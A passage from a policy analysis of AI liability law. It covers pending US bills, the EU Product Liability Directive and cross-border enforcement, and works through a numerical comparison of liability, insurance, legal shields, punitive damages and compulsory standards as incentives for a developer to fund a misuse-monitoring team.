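On October 7, Trahan also proposed the CLAIM Act, a liability bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, Grande reported. She had said in March that she was committed to a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune was drafting another bill on such risks with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

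Trahan has proposed a technical standard in one bill and easier lawsuits in another. If Congress passed both, courts would need to know how one affected the other. They could treat a passing assessment from an IVO as a strong defense, treat it as ordinary evidence, or exclude it. A single clause could settle this and would turn the two laws into a hybrid regime.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability for the new Congress, which begins in January.

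According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. But as of December 1, Trahan was reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by the end of its term, so she would probably have to reintroduce it.

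Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own, but they need 60 votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats will therefore need Republican support or President Trump's signature. Many Republicans and companies want preemption in return, but floor preemption gives them less of it because stricter state laws would remain in force.

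### Europe's strict liability for software

The AI Liability Directive was one of two liability laws for AI that the European Union considered. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sued for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

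The other law, the new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), survived and applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability for defective products, so victims must prove only a defect, their damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The EU's product liability directive covers AI. Article 4 lists software as a product, and recital 13, part of the explanatory text before the articles, names AI systems as an example. The directive applies whether customers download the software or use it online. It also covers components, so the developer of a model can be liable when another company builds that model into a product. Ball's 2025 essay on liability mistakenly says that the EU's liability rules for software exclude AI. He may have been thinking of the AI Liability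 Directive, whose withdrawal the Commission had announced shortly before he wrote.

European victims also get more help with evidence than most American ones. If a victim shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
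- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use; or
- proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. The last one could matter most for frontier models, since even their developers often can't explain a particular output.

Under the directive, breaking a mandatory requirement can create a presumption against the developer, but meeting a voluntary standard is not a defense. A developer escapes liability if the law required the feature that made the product defective, but this would rarely be true of a frontier model. The directive therefore lacks the safe harbor for compliance that many American proposals offer.

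Suppose the gang had instead attacked Lyon's water supply, using a model marketed after the directive took effect. Residents who fell ill could sue, and the gang's crime would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model had also contributed. But the residents would still have to prove the defect, and a model that answers innocent-looking questions may be as safe as people can expect, and therefore not defective.

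The directive also has gaps that matter for catastrophic harm. Only individuals can claim under it, so neither the hotels nor a company in Hugging Face's position would recover anything. A developer is not liable for a product that it never put on the market, which excludes most accidents in internal testing. Developers also have a defense if they show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defense in some cases. The defense could excuse developers from liability for the unfamiliar dangers for which Weil wants strict liability. National negligence law still covers some of these losses, but those claims are harder to prove than they would have been under the withdrawn directive.

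A developer's total liability has no overall limit. The old directive let countries cap total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at 70 million euros or more, but the new one removes that option. A contract also cannot exclude liability to the victim. An American cap or safe harbor would therefore not protect a developer from European claims, and a French court could let victims collect from the developer's assets in Europe.

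### Where any national regime stops

Foreign victims have often struggled in American courts. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, victims sued the parent company in New York. The court sent the case to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989. A hybrid regime could let foreigners claim from its fund or pool, but American developers would then pay more into it. If the regime excluded foreigners, their governments would have less reason to accept American certificates.

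Victims of a foreign developer may face the opposite problem, winning in court but collecting nothing. Homeowners in the American South sued Taishan, a Chinese manufacturer, over drywall that gave off corrosive gases. Taishan ignored the proceedings at first and lost by default. It returned to the litigation only after a judge held it in contempt in 2014 and barred it from doing business in the United States. It agreed to a $248 million settlement in 2019. The ban worked because Taishan or its affiliates wanted access to the American market, which might not matter to a laboratory that gives its model away.

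The European directive partly avoids this problem by letting victims sue an importer or a foreign manufacturer's representative in the EU. The EU's AI Act requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint such a representative, but the representative might be a small office with few assets. An American regime could make foreign developers deposit money or show proof of insurance before American cloud companies hosted their models.

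Open-weight models are harder to control because a ban on hosting does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but if a company uses the software in its own product, victims can sue that company. This works for a hospital's scheduling agent. The gang in the water attack, however, would run the model on its own computers, so victims would have no such company to sue.

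Nuclear law offers a partial model for cooperation. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which took effect in 2015 and includes the United States, generally sends all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Other members must recognize the resulting judgments, and they contribute to an international fund. An AI treaty would need a different rule for choosing the court, because the developer, the servers, the attacker and the victims could all be in different countries. The victims' country is the fairest choice, since victims are the least able to sue abroad.

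A treaty would not bind countries that stayed out of it, and developers there might never contribute to the fund. If one of their models caused a catastrophe, an industry pool would have to pay for a competitor that had avoided both the standard and the premiums. The pool's members would have good reason to object, so a drafter should make the government backstop cover these losses from the first dollar.

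## Compare the regimes on one worked case

In this invented case, a developer has $40 billion in assets. Each year there is a 0.2% chance that criminals will use its model to cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, such as a months-long blackout. The developer could hire a large team to link suspicious accounts and investigate them around the clock. The team would cost $300 million a year and cut the annual chance of catastrophe to 0.1%. The developer also pays $400 million a year in ordinary misuse claims over frauds and small hacks, which the team would not reduce.

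The team is worth $1 billion a year to society (0.1% × $1 trillion), so hiring it produces a net gain of $700 million. A regime deters well if it gives the developer a reason to hire the team. Suppose the developer cares only about its expected costs and, unless stated otherwise, loses every case over harm that its model helped to cause. Without the team, it expects to pay $400 million a year for ordinary claims and $80 million (0.2% × $40 billion) for the catastrophe, or $480 million in total.

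### Tort and contract

Under strict liability, the team would cut the developer's expected cost of the catastrophe from $80 million to $40 million. The team would cost $300 million, so the developer declines. It would decline even if the catastrophe were worse. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the blackout cost that much, the team would be worth $16 billion a year to society but still only $40 million to the developer.

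Negligence does better because a careful defendant escapes liability altogether (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). If courts always found the developer careless without the team and careful with it, hiring the team would save the whole $80 million, which is still far less than $300 million.

Suppose contracts replaced tort law, and customers would suffer 1% of the loss, or $10 billion. The team would save them 0.1% × $10 billion, or $10 million a year, so they would pay at most that much for it. Customers would have to bear 30% of the loss for a bargain with the developer to fund the team.

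### Buying the precaution with legal protection

Suppose a technical standard requires the team, and a developer that meets the standard gains protection in court. Protection from catastrophic claims alone would be worth $80 million to the developer, too little to make it comply. But if the standard required only a published plan costing $1 million, as a bill like Illinois' SB 3444 might, the developer would publish the plan, gain the protection and skip the team. It would no longer have even the $40 million incentive it had under tort law.

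A shield from all misuse claims is worth $480 million to the developer, so it hires the team and comes out $180 million ahead. Catastrophe victims' expected losses fall by $1 billion a year, but victims as a whole give up $480 million in expected payments. Victims of fraud and hacking give up $400 million of that and gain nothing from the team. The developer also has less reason to prevent ordinary misuse. If harm from such misuse rose by more than $700 million a year, society would be better off without the bargain.

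A drafter could get the developer to fund the team with a narrower shield that covers only ordinary misuse claims, much as in the version of Ball's framework with a damage threshold. The developer would pay $300 million for the team and expect to lose $40 million to catastrophic claims. The total of $340 million is less than $480 million, so the developer would comply, and victims of a blackout could still pursue its assets.

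A rebuttable presumption leaves more victims with a remedy, but it is not quite enough to make compliance cheaper than refusal. Suppose it halves the chance that any victim wins. A developer that complies would pay $300 million for the team, $200 million for ordinary claims and $20 million for the catastrophe. That totals $520 million, $40 million more than refusing would cost. The presumption would have to cut payouts by about 59% to change the developer's decision.

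### Putting more money at risk

A fairly priced insurance premium equals the chance of a loss multiplied by the amount of cover. A $300 billion policy would cost $600 million a year without the team and $300 million with it, so the saving would exactly pay for the team. If the developer's own $40 billion remained at risk above the policy limit, $260 billion of cover would be enough.

No insurer sells anything close to that. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, no company's policies appear to total more than $20 billion, and all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Insuring one developer for the full amount would put more than a quarter of that surplus at risk. A $20 billion policy would reward the team with only $20 million a year. Catastrophe bonds would add little. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026)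 estimates that five laboratories could together support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

In practice, cover would also cost more than the fair price. Reti and Weil expect investors to charge 10% to 14% of the cover each year for a bond with an expected loss of 2%. This markup could strengthen the incentive to hire the team, because a discount on a higher premium saves the developer more. At five times the fair price, the saving on $60 billion of cover would pay for the team if the insurer halved the whole premium when the developer hired it. But part of the markup reflects uncertainty, which the team might not reduce, so the discount might be smaller.

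The insurer must also be able to see whether the team does its job. Shavell shows that if insurers can't observe care, compulsory full cover removes any reason for the insured to take care. He expected insurers to find behavior harder to check than equipment, and a team's diligence is behavior. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so one with $50 billion of capital that sold a $300 billion policy would have reason to price only the part it could pay. That would reduce the reward for hiring the team to $50 million. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, and wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

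Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for "shared residual liability", under which frontier developers would cover catastrophic losses that the responsible developer could not pay. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, which make healthy insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Six developers with $40 billion each could together pay a judgment of up to $240 billion. The team would then save the six a combined $240 million a year, still $60 million less than it costs. With eight developers, the saving would be $320 million, more than the team costs, but seven-eighths of it would go to the developer's competitors. Those competitors would need a way to help pay for the team or force the developer to hire it.

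Trout's government guarantee avoids the shortage of private capital. The fee for covering the $960 billion beyond the developer's assets would be $1.92 billion a year without the team and $960 million with it. The team would therefore save $960 million in fees, which brings the total to the full $1 billion when added to the $40 million from tort law. The team would still pay for itself if officials underestimated the risk by a factor of three, but not by a factor of four.

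### Punitive damages after a near miss

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone misuses the model in a way that does $10 million of harm and could easily have caused the blackout. Under Weil's proposal, the court would add punitive damages based on the larger risk. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion without the team and $1 billion with it.

If the court awarded just those amounts, the developer would save only 10% of the difference, or $100 million, by having the team, so it would decline. If the court divided the awards by the 10% chance of a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $2 billion a year without the team and $1 billion with it, so it would accept. Adding the $40 million the developer saves under ordinary tort law changes neither result.

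Dividing a penalty by the chance of punishment is what *Deterrence and Damages* calls the "multiplier principle". Weil's own formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, leaves room for doubt about whether he would apply it. Each plaintiff's award is

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*).

*N* is the expected harm too large to compensate, *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is the total harm that courts can compensate. The last fraction compares how closely the plaintiff's injury and the average injury are linked to the larger risk, and here it equals one. If one plaintiff suffered the whole $10 million in harm, *CP* is $10 million. Weil defines *CT* as *expected* harm, which is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, so *CP* ÷ *CT* is 10 and the award is $20 billion. But he later says that estimating *CT* means finding how much harm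 the system has *actually* done. On that reading, *CT* is $10 million, *CP* ÷ *CT* is one, and the award is $2 billion. A statute based on the formula should specify expected harm.

The larger award is 2,000 times the plaintiff's compensation, so the constitutional objections to Weil's proposal apply strongly. The proposal also depends on fairly frequent near misses. If the yearly chance of a near miss fell below 5%, the award without the team would exceed the developer's $40 billion. Below roughly 3%, the team would no longer pay for itself.

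Weil told AXRP that juries' estimates could be noisy as long as they were not biased. This is true only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose one jury in four awards four times the correct amount and the others award nothing, so that the average award is correct. Without the team, the high award is $80 billion, but the developer can pay only $40 billion. With the team, the high award is $40 billion. The developer loses everything in both cases, so having the team does not reduce what it pays.

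A cheap measure that eliminated near misses without making the blackout less likely would save the developer $2 billion a year, twice what the team saves. The fraction comparing the links can't correct this incentive, because it affects the size of an award only after somebody sues.

### A compulsory standard

A statute could require the developer to hire the team and fine it for refusing, instead of rewarding it for hiring them. Tort law already makes the team worth $40 million to the developer, so the expected fine has to exceed the other $260 million. If inspectors caught one violation in four, the fine would have to be more than $1.04 billion a year. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

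The multiplier principle gives a larger fine of $4 billion, which is the $1 billion of expected harm from going without the team divided by the 25% chance of punishment. The developer would then comply even if the team cost nearly $1 billion. The main advantage of punishing the violation instead of waiting for the catastrophe is that the developer could pay either fine, since both are far smaller than $1 trillion.

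A standard does not determine whether the developer should offer the model at all. Shavell points out that regulated companies need only follow the rules and do not pay for the harm that remains. With the team in place, the expected harm is still $1 billion a year, and the developer bears $40 million of it. If the model were worth $600 million a year after all other costs, society would be better off without it, but the developer would keep it running. A government fee would make the developer consider the remaining harm, as would near-miss awards if near misses were frequent enough.

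### Which results survive different assumptions?

The table shows how much the developer saves each year by hiring the team. That saving is the most it would pay for the team, so the table also applies to teams that cost more or less than $300 million.

| Regime | Yearly saving to the developer | Hires the team at $300 million? | Share of the $1 trillion loss that someone would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
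| Contract alone | $10 million | No | At most 1%, to customers |
| Strict liability | $40 million | No | 4% |
| Negligence, with accurate courts | $80 million | No | 4% |
| Shield from catastrophic claims | $80 million | No | 4%, because the developer turns it down |
| Near-miss damages, not divided | $100 million | No | 4% |
| Rebuttable presumption | $260 million | No | 4%, because the developer turns it down |
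| $300 billion of insurance | $300 million | Breaks even | 30% |
| Shield from ordinary misuse claims | $440 million | Yes | 4% |
| Shield from all misuse claims | $480 million | Yes | None |
| Near-miss damages, divided by 10% | $1 billion | Yes | 4% |
| Government fee and guarantee | $1 billion | Yes | All of it, if the government keeps its promise |
| Strict liability and a compulsory standard with a $4 billion fine | $1.04 billion | Yes | 4% |

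**The developer's assets** affect the results for tort law most. The next table varies only those assets, so ordinary claims stay at $400 million.

| Assets | Strict liability | Negligence | Presumption | Shield from all misuse claims | Near-miss damages, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | $10 million | $208 million | $410 million | Nothing |
| $40 billion | $40 million | $80 million | $260 million | $480 million | $1 billion |
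| $150 billion | $150 million | $300 million | $425 million | $700 million | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |

Strict liability is enough to persuade a developer to hire the team once it has $300 billion to lose, and negligence is enough at $150 billion. Anthropic's total assets in June 2026 were just below $150 billion, but some reports suggest the company is worth $1.5 trillion. If its shareholders could lose that much, either rule would persuade it to hire the team. A shield would then remove victims' claims in exchange for a precaution that tort law already secures. The case for offering legal protection in return for compliance is therefore strongest for developers of moderate wealth.

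It is also weak for a new laboratory with few customers, because the shield's value comes mainly from ordinary claims. A developer with $40 billion in assets would accept a shield from all misuse claims only if its ordinary claims exceeded $220 million a year. Near-miss damages do not change the $5 billion developer's incentive, because it could not pay the award whether or not it had the team.

Compulsory insurance would reach small developers, but each one without the team would pay $600 million a year for a $300 billion policy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may keep out companies whose activities are worthwhile. Weil answers that a developer unable to afford the premium should slow down or change direction. He is probably right here, because the premium is less than a third of the $2 billion expected harm,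 unless the model's benefits go mostly to people who don't pay the developer.

**The standard's accuracy** matters most when compliance brings immunity or avoids a fine. The team is worth its cost to society if it achieves at least 30% of the promised reduction in risk. If it achieved nothing, a developer would still hire it to get the full shield, wasting $300 million a year while victims lost their claims. A compulsory standard with a large enough fine would waste the same money but leave the claims intact. Insurers and juries could stop rewarding the developer for having the team if they noticed that it wasn't working.

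A lenient checker is also a danger. If a developer had more than a 37.5% chance of getting a certificate without the team, it would take that chance instead of spending $300 million. For the shield from ordinary claims, the threshold is 35%.

**The precaution's cost** affects which regimes are adequate but not how they rank. At $30 million, strict liability would be enough to make the developer hire the team, without any legal protection. At $600 million, the team would still benefit society, but neither shield would lead the developer to hire it. At $1.2 billion, the team would cost more than it was worth to society. The $4 billion fine would not make the developer hire it at that price, but a much larger fine would.

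The most doubtful assumption is that the team has no effect on ordinary misuse. Weil argues that largely the same precautions, such as closer monitoring of AI agents, prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes. If the team reduced ordinary claims by 65%, it would save another $260 million, and strict liability would be enough. Developers also have motives besides liability. Reti and Weil say that frontier laboratories already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. So the $40 million may understate how well tort law works. Contract alone would not justify the team's cost under any of these changes, as long as customers bear only 1% of the loss.

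### Scores on the five tests

The scores below run from 0 to 3 and apply to the developer with $40 billion. For deterrence, a regime gets 3 if the team saves the developer at least $1 billion, 2 for at least $300 million, 1 for at least $200 million and 0 for less. For compensation, a regime gets one point if victims of ordinary misuse keep their claims, one if victims of the blackout can pursue the developer's assets, and one if other money would cover at least a quarter of the blackout's cost.

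The scores in the other three columns are judgments. A regime scores low on accuracy if its result depends on a lenient checker or on an estimate of catastrophic risk that nobody can verify. Regimes that charge even a careful developer large sums score low on protecting useful activity. Annual insurance policies adapt to new technology more easily than written standards do. Adding up a row would treat the five tests as equally important, which few legislators would accept.

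| Regime | Deterrence | Compensation | Accuracy | Useful activity | Keeping up with technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Contract alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shield from ordinary misuse claims | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Shield from all misuse claims | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $20 billion of compulsory insurance | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
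| $300 billion of compulsory insurance, if anyone sold it | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Near-miss damages, divided by 10% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Government fee and guarantee | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Negligence and a compulsory standard with a $4 billion fine | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
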